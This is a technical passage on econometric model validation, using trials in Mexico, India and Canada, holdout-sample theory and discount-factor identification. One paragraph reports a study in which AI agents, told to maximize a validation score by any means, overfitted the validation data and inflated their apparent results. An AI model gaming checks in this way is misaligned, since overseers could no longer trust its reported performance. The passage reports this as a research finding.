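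In Todd and Wolpin's model, a married couple decides each year whether to have another child and whether each child aged 6 to 15 will attend school, stay home or, from age 12, work for pay. The couple cannot save or borrow, and looks ahead until the wife is 59. Each family belongs to one of three unobserved types. Todd and Wolpin estimated the model on control families in 1997 and 1998 and on treatment families in 1997, before the payments began. They held out the treatment families' choices in the following school year. To limit the computation, they used only landless families, which left 3,311 of the trial's roughly 24,000 households.

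The next table compares the predictions with the results for children in families eligible for the subsidy. Attendance is in percent and effects are in percentage points. The trial's effect appears twice, once as the gap between the arms in 1998 and once as that gap minus the 1997 gap. The predicted effects are ranges because Todd and Wolpin calculated them separately for the control children in each year and the treatment children in 1997.

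| Children | Attendance with subsidy: actual | Predicted | Effect in trial | Effect net of 1997 gap | Predicted effect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Girls 12–15 | 74.4 | 74.9 | 7.9 | 10.3 | 6.4 to 10.1 |
| Girls 12–15, behind in school | 71.4 | 72.3 | 12.7 | 14.5 | 8.2 to 10.7 |
| Girls 13–15, behind, finished sixth grade | 51.5 | 58.7 | 7.1 | 17.7 | 16.2 to 25.9 |
| Boys 12–15 | 76.3 | 77.1 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 7.7 to 10.8 |
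| Boys 12–15, behind in school | 71.6 | 72.9 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 10.6 to 11.8 |
| Boys 13–15, behind, finished sixth grade | 58.3 | 66.7 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 13.7 to 19.0 |

Nearly all younger children attended school with or without the subsidy, so they provide little test of the model. For children aged 12 to 15, the predicted attendance rates are within a percentage point of the actual rates for both sexes. The errors are larger within narrower age groups. The model predicts that 51.3 percent of girls aged 14 and 15 would attend, but 57.3 percent did, and its prediction for boys of that age is 4.4 points too high.

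The predicted effect was close to the trial's for girls aged 12 to 15, but two to three times too large for boys of that age. The model could still predict the boys' attendance with the subsidy accurately because it overstated their response to the subsidy and understated how many would attend without it, and these errors offset each other. In the control villages in 1998, it predicted that 68.8 percent of these boys would be in school, but 72.5 percent were.

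Todd and Wolpin's measure of the predicted effect hides part of this error because it subtracts actual attendance without the subsidy from predicted attendance with it. If both figures come from the model, the predicted effect is 11 or 12 points in every group of older girls and boys. That is at the top of the trial's range for girls and well above the range for boys.

Sampling error could account for the miss. The comparison for boys is between 262 in the treatment villages and 182 in the control villages. Even if every child were an independent draw, the estimated effect of 3.8 points would have a standard error of about 4.2, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 4-point fall to a 12-point rise. In the full trial, which includes families with land, boys responded about as much as girls. But the estimate for girls is also imprecise, with a corresponding range of about −1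 to 17 points, so the model's success in predicting it is weaker evidence of fit.

Randomization makes the arms alike only on average, so small groups within them can differ by chance. In 1997, before anyone had received a payment, attendance among girls aged 13 to 15 who were behind in school but had finished sixth grade was 40.9 percent in the control villages and 30.3 percent in the treatment villages. This initial gap is why the two estimates of the trial's effect on these girls are so far apart.

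The government later extended the program to many of the control villages. If families there had expected this, they might already have changed their plans. Todd and Wolpin reasoned that, in that case, the model would fit the control arm worse in 1998 than in 1997, but they found no strong sign of a worse fit. For boys aged 12 to 15, the prediction was exact in 1997 and 3.7 points too low in 1998, but chance could easily produce a change of that size.

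Todd and Wolpin also simulated other payment schedules. The model predicts that ending the payments for grades 3 to 5 and raising the later ones by 43 percent would add more than a tenth of a year to average schooling at about the same total cost. The trial data can't be used to test this prediction, because every eligible family faced the same schedule and the experiment lasted only two years. The model's prediction for ninth-grade completion also gives reason to doubt its long-run predictions. It predicts that about 20 percent of girls and 23 percent of boys will finish ninth grade without a subsidy, but about 31 percent of each sex aged 16 to 20 in eligible families had done so.

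### What the control arm cannot reveal

The wage argument fails if a program affects people in some way other than through their budgets. The stigma example in Todd and Wolpin's later survey shows why. Suppose a single mother has other income $y$, could earn $w$, and values staying home at $\alpha$. The benefit is $b$, and claiming it costs her $\varphi$ in shame or inconvenience. If an extra dollar is worth the same to her whether or not she works, her options are worth:

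- work: $y+w$
- stay home without welfare: $y+\alpha$
- stay home on welfare: $y+\alpha+b-\varphi$

Women in the control arm have only the first two options, so the stigma $\varphi$ does not enter the likelihood of their choices.

Suppose a woman could earn $1,000 a month and qualifies for a monthly benefit of $400. If she feels no stigma from claiming it, she will choose between work and home as a control woman who could earn $600 does. If the stigma is equivalent to losing $100 a month, she will behave like a control woman who could earn $700. If it exceeds $400, she will decline the benefit, and the program will have no effect on her. The control data show how women at each of these wages behave, but not which of them is the right comparison, because that depends on the size of the stigma.

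Researchers can estimate the stigma from the treatment arm, where some eligible women decline the benefit. But if a survey understates some women's incomes and wrongly counts them as eligible, their failure to claim will look like stigma. Researchers can't use the control arm to check the estimate directly, because stigma doesn't affect what control women do.

PROGRESA could have had a direct effect too. Parents might have been proud to take part, or might have taken the payments as official advice that schooling matters. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2009), in *Education Choices in Mexico*, allowed for this with a model in which a peso of the grant can affect schooling differently from a peso of wages. They estimated the model on both arms of the trial, so neither arm remains as a holdout sample.

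Wolpin has objected that Attanasio and colleagues did not need both arms. According to Todd and Wolpin's survey, he argued that their model does not fully specify the problem of maximizing utility within a budget, so a model in which the program has no direct effect on utility would fit any data equally well. If Wolpin is right, a difference between the estimated effects of grants and wages is not evidence of pride or stigma, and the researchers could have held out one arm.

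Parents may not treat all pesos alike. Todd and Wolpin describe a study by Angelucci and Attanasio (2013) of the same program in Mexican cities. Angelucci and Attanasio used data from families not receiving the payments to estimate how spending on food varied with total spending. Because richer families spent a smaller share on food, the estimates implied that the payments would lower that share, but it rose. The government paid the money to women, and Angelucci and Attanasio suggest that this changed who decided how to spend it. Among households headed by single women, the estimated relationship was stable before and after the program. The study compared matched areas rather than randomly assigned ones, so differences between the areas could explain part of the result.

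### Paying teachers to attend

Researchers can also estimate a model on the treatment arm and predict the control arm. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2011), in *Incentives Work*, did this with a trial in rural Rajasthan, India, where the NGO Seva Mandir ran single-teacher schools. In 2003 it chose 120 schools and randomly assigned half to a new pay scheme. Seven closed before the scheme began, leaving 57 treatment schools and 56 control schools.

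Each treatment teacher received a camera with a tamper-proof clock, and a student photographed the class at the start and end of every day. A teacher who attended $d$ days in a month earned, in rupees,

$$\pi(d)=500+50\max\{0,\,d-10\}$$

Control teachers earned 1,000 rupees regardless of attendance. In unannounced visits, treatment teachers were absent 21 percent of the time and control teachers 42 percent.

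In the simplest version of the model, a teacher on day $t$ who has already worked $d$ days this month goes to work with probability

$$P(\text{work})=\Phi\big(EV(t+1,d+1)-EV(t+1,d)-\mu\big)$$

Here $EV$ is the expected value of the rest of the month and $\mu$ is the average value of a day off compared with a day at school. The difference between the two $EV$ terms is what an extra day of attendance adds to future pay, converted into utility. A teacher who has worked five days and has five left can reach ten at most, so an extra day adds nothing to future pay. The count resets the next month, and attendance can raise pay again. Duflo and colleagues found that attendance jumped at the start of a month among teachers who had fallen short of the threshold in the previous one, but not among those who had passed it.

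These changes in the reward for attendance let economists estimate how teachers respond to money. The control arm has no such changes, because a control teacher earned the same for 5 days as for 20, and it has nothing comparable to the Mexican child wages. Todd and Wolpin's survey gives another reason to estimate the model on the treatment arm, which is that the trial introduced cameras as well as bonuses. A model estimated on control teachers could at best have predicted the effect of the bonuses, while the treatment teachers may also have responded to the daily monitoring.

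Duflo and colleagues predicted the control arm by setting the bonus to zero. The next table gives average days worked per month, out of about 22 on which a teacher had to decide whether to work. The last column is for a pay rule that Seva Mandir introduced later.

| Model | Treatment | Control | New pay rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Actual** | **17.2** | **12.9** | **17.4** |
| Identical teachers, independent shocks | 17.2 | 1.3 | 21.5 |
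| Lasting differences between teachers, independent shocks | 17.3 | 7.0 | 20.0 |
| Identical teachers, persistent shocks | 16.9 | 1.4 | 21.5 |
| Persistent shocks, tastes from one group | 16.3 | 1.2 | 21.6 |
| Persistent shocks, tastes from two groups | 16.8 | 12.9 | 17.8 |
| Yesterday's attendance matters | 18.4 | 9.8 | 20.2 |
| Same, using only days near the end of a month | 17.6 | 11.3 | 19.3 |
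| Same, all days, with test scores and local attendance | 18.2 | 10.6 | 19.9 |

The simplest model matches the treatment arm almost exactly but predicts that control teachers will work only 1.3 days out of 22. Its estimate of $\mu$ is 1.564, so the probability of working without a bonus is $\Phi(-1.564)$, or about 6 percent.

The error arises because some teachers attend regularly whatever the pay. These teachers pass the ten-day threshold early in the month and keep coming, while those who are often absent remain below it. A model with identical teachers and independent shocks can explain this difference in attendance only through the bonus, so its estimates imply that teachers care a great deal about money and would rarely work without it. In this model, a 1 percent larger bonus would raise attendance by about 1.1 percent, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 percent in the models that Duflo and colleagues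 preferred.

The preferred models allow for both differences between teachers and persistence from day to day. One represents persistence through shocks that carry over, such as an illness, and the others make the value of a day off depend on whether the teacher worked the day before. According to Todd and Wolpin's survey, two specifications performed similarly when checked against the control arm. This is unsurprising, because both approaches separate habitual attendance from the response to money and rely on the same change in incentives when a new month begins. The control arm's average attendance is also a single number, so models that predict different patterns of clustering in absences can match it equally well.

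Even so, the model with persistent shocks and two groups of teachers predicts the average best, matching it exactly. The version with yesterday's attendance that uses all the days predicts three days too few, a miss of about five standard errors. Its two variants come closer, and their misses could be due to chance, but the last variant is not a pure forecast because it uses attendance at nearby control schools.

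The exact match is also less impressive because Duflo and colleagues used the control arm to choose between specifications as well as to test them. Todd and Wolpin write that the combination of cameras and bonuses does not affect the check. But setting the bonus to zero removes only the money, so any pressure that teachers felt from daily monitoring remains in the estimate of $\mu$.

Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the check assumes monitoring had no effect of its own, and they take the accurate prediction as a sign that it had none. But the same comparison cannot establish both that the model is right and that monitoring had no effect. If the cameras raised attendance and the model overstated the response to money, the prediction could still be accurate because the two would offset each other.

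The cameras stayed in place when the pay rule changed, so they do not affect this second test. From December 2006, teachers earned 700 rupees for up to 12 days and 70 rupees for each further day. Average attendance rose only from 17.2 to 17.4 days. The two-group model's prediction for the new rule was again the closest, at 17.8 days, but it had predicted 16.8 under the old rule, a rise of a full day. The other preferred models predicted rises of 1.7 or 1.8 days. All of them therefore overstated the response, unless something else lowered attendance at the same time. The data cannot rule this out, because no control arm faced the old rule in that period.

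Duflo and colleagues used the two-group model to look for a cheaper pay scheme. They calculated that paying 75 rupees for each day beyond the 21st would keep average attendance at 17 days and cut costs by 22 percent. This forecast is much less reliable than the prediction for the control arm, because teachers had faced only thresholds of 10 and 12 days, and the model had overstated the effect of moving from one to the other.

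### Mixed results from other studies

Lise, Seitz and Smith (2003) tested a job-search model on the Self-Sufficiency Project, a Canadian trial that offered welfare recipients an earnings supplement for up to three years if they found full-time work within 12 months. According to Todd and Wolpin's survey, Lise and colleagues chose the model's parameters to match single women in the control arm, separately for British Columbia and New Brunswick. They then predicted how quickly women in the treatment arm would move from welfare to work.

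The predictions were very accurate in British Columbia, but in New Brunswick the model predicted that more women would find work than did. This error counts against the model even though the provinces differ, because the New Brunswick parameters came from that province's own control arm. Lise and colleagues found that the model could match the data if looking for a job took more effort in New Brunswick than in British Columbia. That may be true, but they needed the treatment arm to discover it, so the improved match is within-sample fit rather than a successful prediction.

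A model can also predict well without assuming that people plan ahead. Todd and Wolpin's survey describes how Leite, Narayan and Skoufias (2015) used a static model of school and work to predict the effects of PROGRESA and a similar program in Ecuador. Parents in the model decide about each child separately and consider only the current period, yet its forecasts were reliable when compared with the trials. Accurate predictions of short-run attendance are therefore weak evidence for Todd and Wolpin's assumption that parents plan ahead.

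## Why hold data out at all

Researchers who leave one arm of a trial out of estimation get less precise parameter estimates. Schorfheide and Wolpin (2012), in *On the Use of Holdout Samples for Model Selection*, point out that holding out data is hard to justify in Bayesian statistics, which calls for using the whole sample both to estimate models and to judge them. Todd and Wolpin, who held out an arm themselves, concede that there would be no rigorous reason to do so if researchers never searched over specifications.

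### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian researcher begins with a prior, a probability distribution that describes beliefs about the parameters before seeing the data. The marginal likelihood of a model $M$ is the probability of the data $y$, averaged over that prior:

$$p(y\mid M)=\int p(y\mid\theta,M)\,p(\theta\mid M)\,d\theta$$

If two models seemed equally plausible beforehand, the ratio of their marginal likelihoods gives the odds between them afterward.

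This average penalizes flexibility automatically. Suppose ten people decide whether to work. Model A fixes the probability of working at one half, while model B allows any probability from 0 to 1 and treats them all as equally likely. If five people work, the best-fitting version of B is identical to A. Yet B's marginal likelihood is only 1/2,772, against 1/1,024 for A, because most of the probabilities B allows fit badly. If nine people work, B's marginal likelihood rises to 1/110, about nine times A's, which is still 1/1,024.

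The marginal likelihood also resembles an out-of-sample test, because it is the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to each observation given only the earlier ones. Under model B, the first person works with probability 1/2. If that person works, the probability that the second does too rises to 2/3.

Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, argues forcefully against holding data out, mainly in economic forecasting, because the best ways of comparing models use the full sample and discarding data must have a drawback. When marginal likelihoods are hard to compute, researchers can approximate a comparison of them with the Schwarz criterion, $k\ln n-2\ln L$, where $k$ is the number of parameters, $n$ the sample size and $L$ the maximized likelihood, and choose the model with the lowest value. Diebold adds that a holdout can increase the scope for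 specification search, because a researcher can also try different sample splits.

### Penalties that ignore the search

These arguments assume that the researcher chose the model and the prior without looking at the data. Suppose a researcher sees that nine of the ten people work, and only then proposes model C, which fixes the probability at 0.9. Model C has no free parameters to penalize, and its marginal likelihood is about 0.039, more than four times that of model B. The calculation is correct, but the researcher took the 0.9 from the same data used to evaluate the model.

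Specification search is usually subtle. A researcher may change a functional form or add an unobserved type to correct a poor fit, and each change may be reasonable. But a penalty for the number of parameters in the final model doesn't account for the alternatives the researcher tried and dropped.

Suppose a researcher with 1,000 observations tries 20 irrelevant variables one at a time and keeps the one that improves the fit most. The published model then has just one extra parameter, which the Schwarz criterion favors including if it raises $2\ln L$ by more than $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9. A single irrelevant variable passes this threshold by chance less than 1 percent of the time, but the best of 20 independent ones passes about 16 percent of the time. Under the Akaike criterion, which requires an increase of only 2, the chance rises from 16 percent for one variable to 97 percent for the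 best of 20.

Diebold acknowledges that all these procedures are open to strategic data mining in finite samples, and refers to simulation methods that can correct for it. To use them, a structural researcher would need a record of every specification tried, including those abandoned during estimation.

### Two modelers paid for fit

Schorfheide and Wolpin developed a formal argument for holdouts from the worry about specification search. In their example, a policymaker has run a trial of a school subsidy at one level and wants to predict its effect at another. Comparing the trial's two arms gives the effect of the subsidy offered, but no basis for extrapolating to another level. The policymaker therefore hires two modelers and pays each according to how well their model fits.

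A linear regression stands in for each structural model. For household $i$ and modeler $j$,

$$y_i=\beta_j x_{ij}+\theta s_i+u_i,\qquad \theta=\beta_j$$

where $y_i$ is school attendance, $s_i$ is the subsidy, $x_{ij}$ is a characteristic of the household and $u_i$ is random noise. The modelers disagree about which characteristic matters. Like the family budget in Todd and Wolpin's model of Mexican schooling, the restriction $\theta=\beta_j$ lets a modeler infer the effect of a subsidy from households that never received one.

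Suppose first that the policymaker hands over all the data and pays each modeler the log marginal likelihood that they report. For an honest modeler, this is

$$\ln p(Y\mid M_j)=\text{constant}-\tfrac12 Q_j-\tfrac12\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\sum_i (x_{ij}+s_i)^2}{\lambda^2}\right)$$

Here $Q_j$ measures how badly the model fits, and $\lambda^2$ is the precision of the prior, which is centered on zero. The last term penalizes flexibility and grows as the prior becomes vaguer.

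A modeler can increase this payment by dropping the restriction $\theta=\beta_j$, which frees a coefficient and improves the fit. Freeing the coefficient also raises the penalty, which would normally offset some of the gain. The modeler avoids this by centering the prior on the estimates, so that most of the prior lies where the likelihood is high. The narrower the new prior, the smaller the penalty. Schorfheide and Wolpin conclude that, under a mild condition on the prior, the resulting payment is always at least as large as the payment for honest reporting.

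If both modelers do this, the policymaker learns nothing by hiring them. Without the restriction, only the difference between the arms reveals $\theta$, so both report an estimate almost identical to the one the policymaker could have calculated alone. They also overstate its precision because they use the data twice, once to choose the prior and once to update it. If the prior has the same weight as the data, the correct standard error is about 1.4 times the reported one.

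### Paying for honest predictions

Now suppose the policymaker withholds some of the outcomes. Each modeler reports a probability density for the difference in average attendance between the arms of the full trial. The policymaker then reveals the difference and pays each modeler the logarithm of the density they gave to that value. Afterward, the policymaker releases all the data so the modelers can re-estimate their parameters. The final estimates therefore use the whole sample, and withholding outcomes loses information only in the choice between models.

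This payment makes honesty the best policy. Let $p(z)$ be the density that a modeler believes and $q(z)$ the one they report. By the modeler's own beliefs, the expected gain from reporting $q$ instead of $p$ is

$$\int p(z)\ln\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\,dz\;\le\;\ln\int p(z)\,\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\,dz=\ln\int q(z)\,dz=\ln 1=0$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality. The logarithm curves downward, so the average of a set of numbers' logarithms cannot exceed the logarithm of their average. The two $p(z)$ terms cancel, leaving the total probability under $q$, which is 1. So no other report can score higher on average than the honest one. Schorfheide and Wolpin trace this result to Winkler (1969).

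For example, a modeler who thinks attendance has a 70 percent chance of rising expects a score of −0.61 if she reports 70 percent. Reporting 90 percent lowers her expected score to −0.76, and reporting 50 percent lowers it to −0.69. The logarithm is essential because if the policymaker paid in proportion to the probability itself, she would do best by claiming that a rise was certain.

The rule rewards modelers for reporting what they believe, whether or not it is true, so a modeler who believes in an overfitted model still expects to do best by reporting its predictions.

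### What the simulation found

Schorfheide and Wolpin simulated a trial with 1,000 households in which half received a subsidy of 2. The policymaker wants to predict the effect of a subsidy of 4. Each model is equally likely to be true, and the data are noisy. Even an ideal Bayesian analysis of the full sample would favor the true model only 68 percent of the time.

In a simulation, excess risk, the average squared gap between the policymaker's prediction and the one from the ideal analysis, was about 9.5 without a holdout and much lower with one. The exact figures depend on the simulation's settings, so the comparison matters more than the level.

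The best design withheld half of the outcomes and gave the modelers data from only one arm. When they received equal numbers of outcomes from both arms, releasing about 30 percent was best, but the excess risk was higher than under the one-arm design. Releasing more outcomes makes the modelers' predictions more precise but leaves less data to test them.

Even the best holdout design picked the same model as the ideal analysis only about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin flip. Without a holdout, the policymaker would have ranked the models almost exactly as the ideal analysis did. Nearly all the excess risk arose because the modelers abandoned the restriction. In the simulated data, the household characteristic contains twice as much information about $\theta$ as the subsidy does, so a modeler who drops the restriction loses two thirds of the information. The holdout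 is a rather poor way to choose between models, and it helps mainly by giving modelers a reason to stick to their theories.

Schorfheide and Wolpin's claim that only a holdout can discourage data mining seems too strong. The policymaker could get the same benefit if modelers committed to a model and a prior before seeing any outcomes, and could then use all the data to compare the models. But that commitment would be hard to keep with a large dynamic model, because its problems often appear only when someone tries to estimate it.

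### If the theory is wrong

The simulation assumes that one of the two models is exactly right, so loosening that model's restriction can only make predictions worse. In real applications, the restriction may be false. If parents respond differently to a peso of subsidy than to a peso of wages, a model that doesn't treat the two as equal may predict better.

In an earlier version of the argument, which Schorfheide and Wolpin circulated in 2011, the modelers have such doubts. Each can also consider a more flexible model without the restriction and report whichever model the data favor. Modelers who see both arms can test the restriction. When the subsidy has a small effect, the modeler with the true model still abandons it in about a quarter of samples. When the effect is large, the modeler with the wrong model abandons it in up to about 60 percent of samples.

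With data from only one arm, neither modeler can test the restriction, so both keep it. This helps in the simulation because the policymaker wants results from the restricted models. In practice, it would also prevent modelers from discovering that their theories are wrong. The policymaker could still discover this from the held-out arm if both predictions were far off, but the payment scheme only ranks the two models and has no rule for rejecting both.

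Specification search can also be useful because, as Schorfheide and Wolpin concede, it tends to eliminate models that clearly do not fit. Duflo and colleagues' first model of Indian teachers failed so badly in the control arm that it was useless. They found better models by revising it, but they no longer had an independent test.

The simulation also simplifies the search. Its modelers either report honestly or remove the restriction completely, while a real researcher makes many smaller changes to a nonlinear model and may stop at any point. Schorfheide and Wolpin expect their conclusion to hold more generally for randomized trials, but they call this speculation.

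### Holdouts that researchers have already seen

The incentive works only if the modelers cannot see the held-out outcomes. Schorfheide and Wolpin knew of no policymaker who had used a holdout to choose between models. In the studies they cite, researchers had access to both arms and chose to set one aside. Their argument applies to those studies only if the researchers acted as though they had never seen the arm they set aside. Todd and Wolpin say that anyone who commits to a holdout must develop the model entirely on the remaining data, but readers usually cannot check whether the researchers did so.

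Held-out data are almost impossible to keep secret when the dataset is public. Governments often publish a trial's effect before outside researchers start modeling it, and that effect, the difference between the trial's arms, is what Schorfheide and Wolpin's modelers have to predict. A modeler who already knew the figure could put nearly all the probability on it and earn an arbitrarily high score.

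Knowing a trial's result can influence even an honest researcher. Suppose 20 defensible specifications predict effects of 1, 2, 3, and so on up to 20 percentage points. If the trial found an effect in that range, at least one specification will be within half a point of it. A researcher who knows the result may keep revising the model until its prediction is that close, then stop. Anyone who models PROGRESA today faces this problem, because its effects on schooling have been in print for two decades.

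Reusing a holdout can mislead researchers even if they never see the individual records. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 randomly generated variables and a label chosen by coin flip. A simulated analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both samples, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a prediction rule. The rule was more than 63 percent accurate on the holdout, although no rule could be expected to do better than 50 percent on new data. Cross-validation would not have solved the problem, because the analyst had already used the holdout to choose the variables.

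An economist who tries a few dozen specifications uses the holdout far less than that. Experience in machine learning, where researchers reuse the same test sets for years, is also more reassuring than the theory. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes how other researchers built new versions of two popular image tests. Models generally scored lower on the new versions, but there was little or no sign that reusing the old ones had caused overfitting.

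The researcher's aim affects how much overfitting occurs. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) studied AI agents that developed models by repeatedly checking them against validation data. When the agents had direct access to the data and instructions to maximize the score by any means, they overfitted badly. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the result on untouched data. These agents were in a position closer to that of Schorfheide and Wolpin's modelers, who have all the data and earn more for a better fit.

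Limiting what researchers learn from each check reduces the danger. Dwork and colleagues designed a procedure that reveals almost nothing about the holdout unless its result differs clearly from the training result, and then reports the holdout result with noise added. Bertran and colleagues told their agents only whether each new model beat the previous best, and the agents did at least as well as those that saw full scores. A statistical agency could similarly keep one arm of a trial private and check models on request. It could not release detailed tables by age and sex, since *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) finds that more detailed feedback requires a larger test set.

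Small samples limit how much such a service could guarantee. With 5,000 validation cases and up to 50 submissions, Bertran and colleagues' basic formula guarantees that the measured accuracy is within 2.4 percentage points of the truth for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh improvement. With 500 cases, those margins grow to about 7.5 and 15 points. The school subsidy in Mexico raised older girls' attendance by roughly 8 to 10 points, so margins that wide could hide the whole effect.

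## Why good fit does not reveal the discount factor

Unless the researcher restricts flow utility, every discount factor β that is at least 0 and below 1 can fit the choices perfectly. Rust published a version of this result in 1994, and Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out which parts of a model cannot be determined from choice data. A random holdout sample can expose an overfitted model, but without such a restriction, neither it nor a larger sample can show how much people care about the future.

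### Why any discount factor can fit

Suppose the researcher has enough data to know the choice probabilities and transition probabilities exactly. The taste shocks have the usual extreme value distribution, and one option, $r$, has a flow utility of zero in every state. For any option $a$, Hotz and Miller's rearrangement of the logit formula then gives

$$\bar V(x)=v(a,x)-\log P(a\mid x)$$

The value $v(a,x)$ consists of this period's flow utility and the discounted future, so there is one such equation for each option and state. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, stack these equations into matrices, which makes the result easy to see. Let $F_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under option $a$, $I$ the identity matrix, and $\psi_a$ the list of values of $-\log P(a\mid x)$ across states. Then

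$$(I-\beta F_a)\bar V=u_a+\psi_a$$

For option $r$, flow utility is zero, so the equation gives the value of every state:

$$\bar V=(I-\beta F_r)^{-1}\psi_r$$

Substituting this into the equation for any other option gives that option's flow utility:

$$u_a=(I-\beta F_a)(I-\beta F_r)^{-1}\psi_r-\psi_a$$

The inverse exists for every β below 1. Everything else on the right-hand side comes from the data, so the researcher can pick any β and calculate the utilities that go with it.

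These utilities reproduce the observed choices exactly. By construction, $v(a,x)$ equals $\bar V(x)+\log P(a\mid x)$. Because the choice probabilities sum to 1, summing $e^{v(a,x)}$ over the options gives $e^{\bar V(x)}$. So $\bar V$ satisfies the Bellman equation, which has only one solution when β is below 1, and the logit formula returns the probabilities the researcher started with.

Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With 90 mileage bins and two options, Rust's bus data contain 90 replacement probabilities. An unrestricted utility function has 90 values to estimate, which leaves no information for estimating β. This is why Rust's unrestricted cost function fitted equally well for a patient manager and a myopic one.

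The other checks on fit do not help identify the discount factor either. Two models with the same choice probabilities and the same transition probabilities give every possible history the same probability. They therefore predict identical tables of transitions and spell lengths, and fit equally well in any holdout sample whose members faced the same rules.

### An engine that is new or old

A smaller version of the bus problem shows how utility adjusts to β. An engine is either new or old. It will be old next period if the manager keeps it, whatever its state now, and new if the manager replaces it. The manager keeps 90 percent of new engines and 50 percent of old ones. Replacing has a utility of zero, so the utility of keeping an engine is this period's gain from keeping it rather than replacing it.

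Because replacing leads to a new engine from either state, it has the same value in both. The difference in value between starting next period with a new engine and with an old one is therefore

$$\bar V(\text{new})-\bar V(\text{old})=\log\frac{0.5}{0.1}=1.609$$

A manager who keeps an engine gives up this advantage. To explain the observed choices, the flow utility of keeping must equal the log-odds of keeping plus the discounted value of what the manager gives up:

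$$u(\text{keep},\text{new})=2.197+1.609\,\beta,\qquad u(\text{keep},\text{old})=0+1.609\,\beta$$

| β | Utility of keeping a new engine | Utility of keeping an old engine | New engines kept | Old engines kept |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2.197 | 0 | 90% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 3.002 | 0.805 | 90% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 3.646 | 1.448 | 90% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 3.791 | 1.593 | 90% | 50% |

A myopic manager keeps half of the old engines because keeping and replacing are equally good this period. A manager with β = 0.9 also keeps half, because keeping is better this period by 1.448 units, which exactly offsets the benefit of having a new engine next period. The two managers make the same choices, so an economist cannot tell from any record of those choices which manager made them.

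With information about payoffs, a researcher could determine the discount factor, β. If an engineer could establish that keeping an old engine is worth 0.8 units more than replacing it, β would have to be about 0.5. But the spread of the taste shocks sets the size of a unit, so a researcher with a figure in dollars would also need to know how many dollars a unit is worth.

### What else the data leave open

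The example assumes a known distribution for the shocks and a utility of zero for replacement. Magnac and Thesmar show that the researcher must supply both, along with β, before the data determine the remaining utilities. Choices in a static model reveal the difference in utility between two options, but in a dynamic model they reveal only the difference in total value, which includes future utility.

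Setting one option's utility to zero in every state can change the estimate of β. Suppose replacing a new engine is worth 0.4 units more than replacing an old one, because the company can sell the newer engine. The utility of keeping an old engine is then 2.009β instead of 1.609β. If that utility is 0.8, the correct value of β is about 0.4, but a researcher who ignored the resale value would report about 0.5.

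The shock distribution matters even more. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, describe work by Norets and Tang (2014) on models whose utility function has a fixed form. When the distribution may differ from the assumed one, the data are consistent with a range of values of β instead of a single value. With no restrictions on it beyond continuity and conditional independence, that range is the whole interval from 0 to 1.

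Unobserved types add unknowns. Magnac and Thesmar examined a short panel with two types and found that, within limits, the researcher can assign almost any behavior to one type and still match the data by adjusting the other. This problem is less serious with longer panels. Newer methods sometimes let the researcher recover each type's choice probabilities, and each type then provides its own evidence about utility and β.

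Choices reveal some parameters whatever the value of β. Suppose firms decide each year whether to operate in a market, and that entering is costly but leaving is free. Compare a firm that operated last year with one that did not, when both face the same market conditions. If the two firms make the same choice this year, they have the same prospects next year, so any difference in how likely they are to operate must come from the entry cost. If 90 percent of the firms that operated last year stay and 20 percent of the others enter, the entry cost is the difference between the two log-odds, 3.58 units, at every β. If firms can also sell their equipment when they leave, the same calculation gives the entry cost minus the resale value.

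### Exclusion restrictions

To learn about β, economists look for something that changes the future consequences of a choice without changing its current payoff. Only people who care about the future would respond to it.

Abbring and Daljord give an example from Medicare's drug insurance. Under one price schedule, patients paid 25 percent of the cost of their drugs while their total spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, then the full cost until spending reached $5,726. A prescription costs a patient the same whether spending so far is $1,000 or $2,400, but at $2,400 the patient is closer to paying full cost. Someone who plans ahead may cut back before reaching $2,510, whereas a myopic patient would wait until the price rose.

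In another example, Rossi (2018) observed that drivers in a gasoline rewards program bought gasoline more often as they approached the number of points needed for a reward. If points do not affect the current benefit of a full tank, the increase is evidence about how drivers discount the reward.

An exclusion restriction is the assumption that flow utility is equal at two combinations of option and state whose future consequences differ. This assumption may be false. Patients who have already spent $2,400 are probably sicker than those who have spent $1,000, so the same drug may be worth more to them. Drivers with many points may drive more. The researcher would need to compare patients who are equally sick, or drivers who drive the same amount.

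Adding a third state to the engine example shows how the method works. A kept engine now goes from new to worn and from worn to old, and an old engine stays old. The manager replaces 10 percent of worn engines and 50 percent of old ones. Suppose that new and worn engines cost the same to run, so the utility of keeping them is equal. Keeping a new engine leads to a worn one, and keeping a worn engine leads to an old one, which is worth 1.609 units less. Any difference between how often the manager keeps new and worn engines must come from this future loss:

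$$\beta=\frac{\text{log-odds of keeping a new engine}-\text{log-odds of keeping a worn engine}}{1.609}$$

A myopic manager would replace new engines as often as worn ones, 10 percent of the time. If the manager replaces 5 percent of new engines, β is 0.46, and if he replaces 2.5 percent, β is 0.91. The estimate of β is therefore sensitive to small differences in behavior. With 1,000 observations of new engines and a replacement rate of 2.5 percent, its standard error would be about 0.13, even if the researcher knew the other probabilities exactly.

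### Why there may be more than one answer

The engine example has a single solution because replacement resets the problem. The value of replacing is the same in every state, so the future loss from keeping a worn engine does not depend on β. Abbring and Daljord prove that β is also unique in problems where one option ends the decision process, provided the future consequences differ.

In most other problems, the size of the future gain depends on β. The exclusion restriction then implies

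$$\text{observed difference in log-odds}=\beta\,D(\beta)$$

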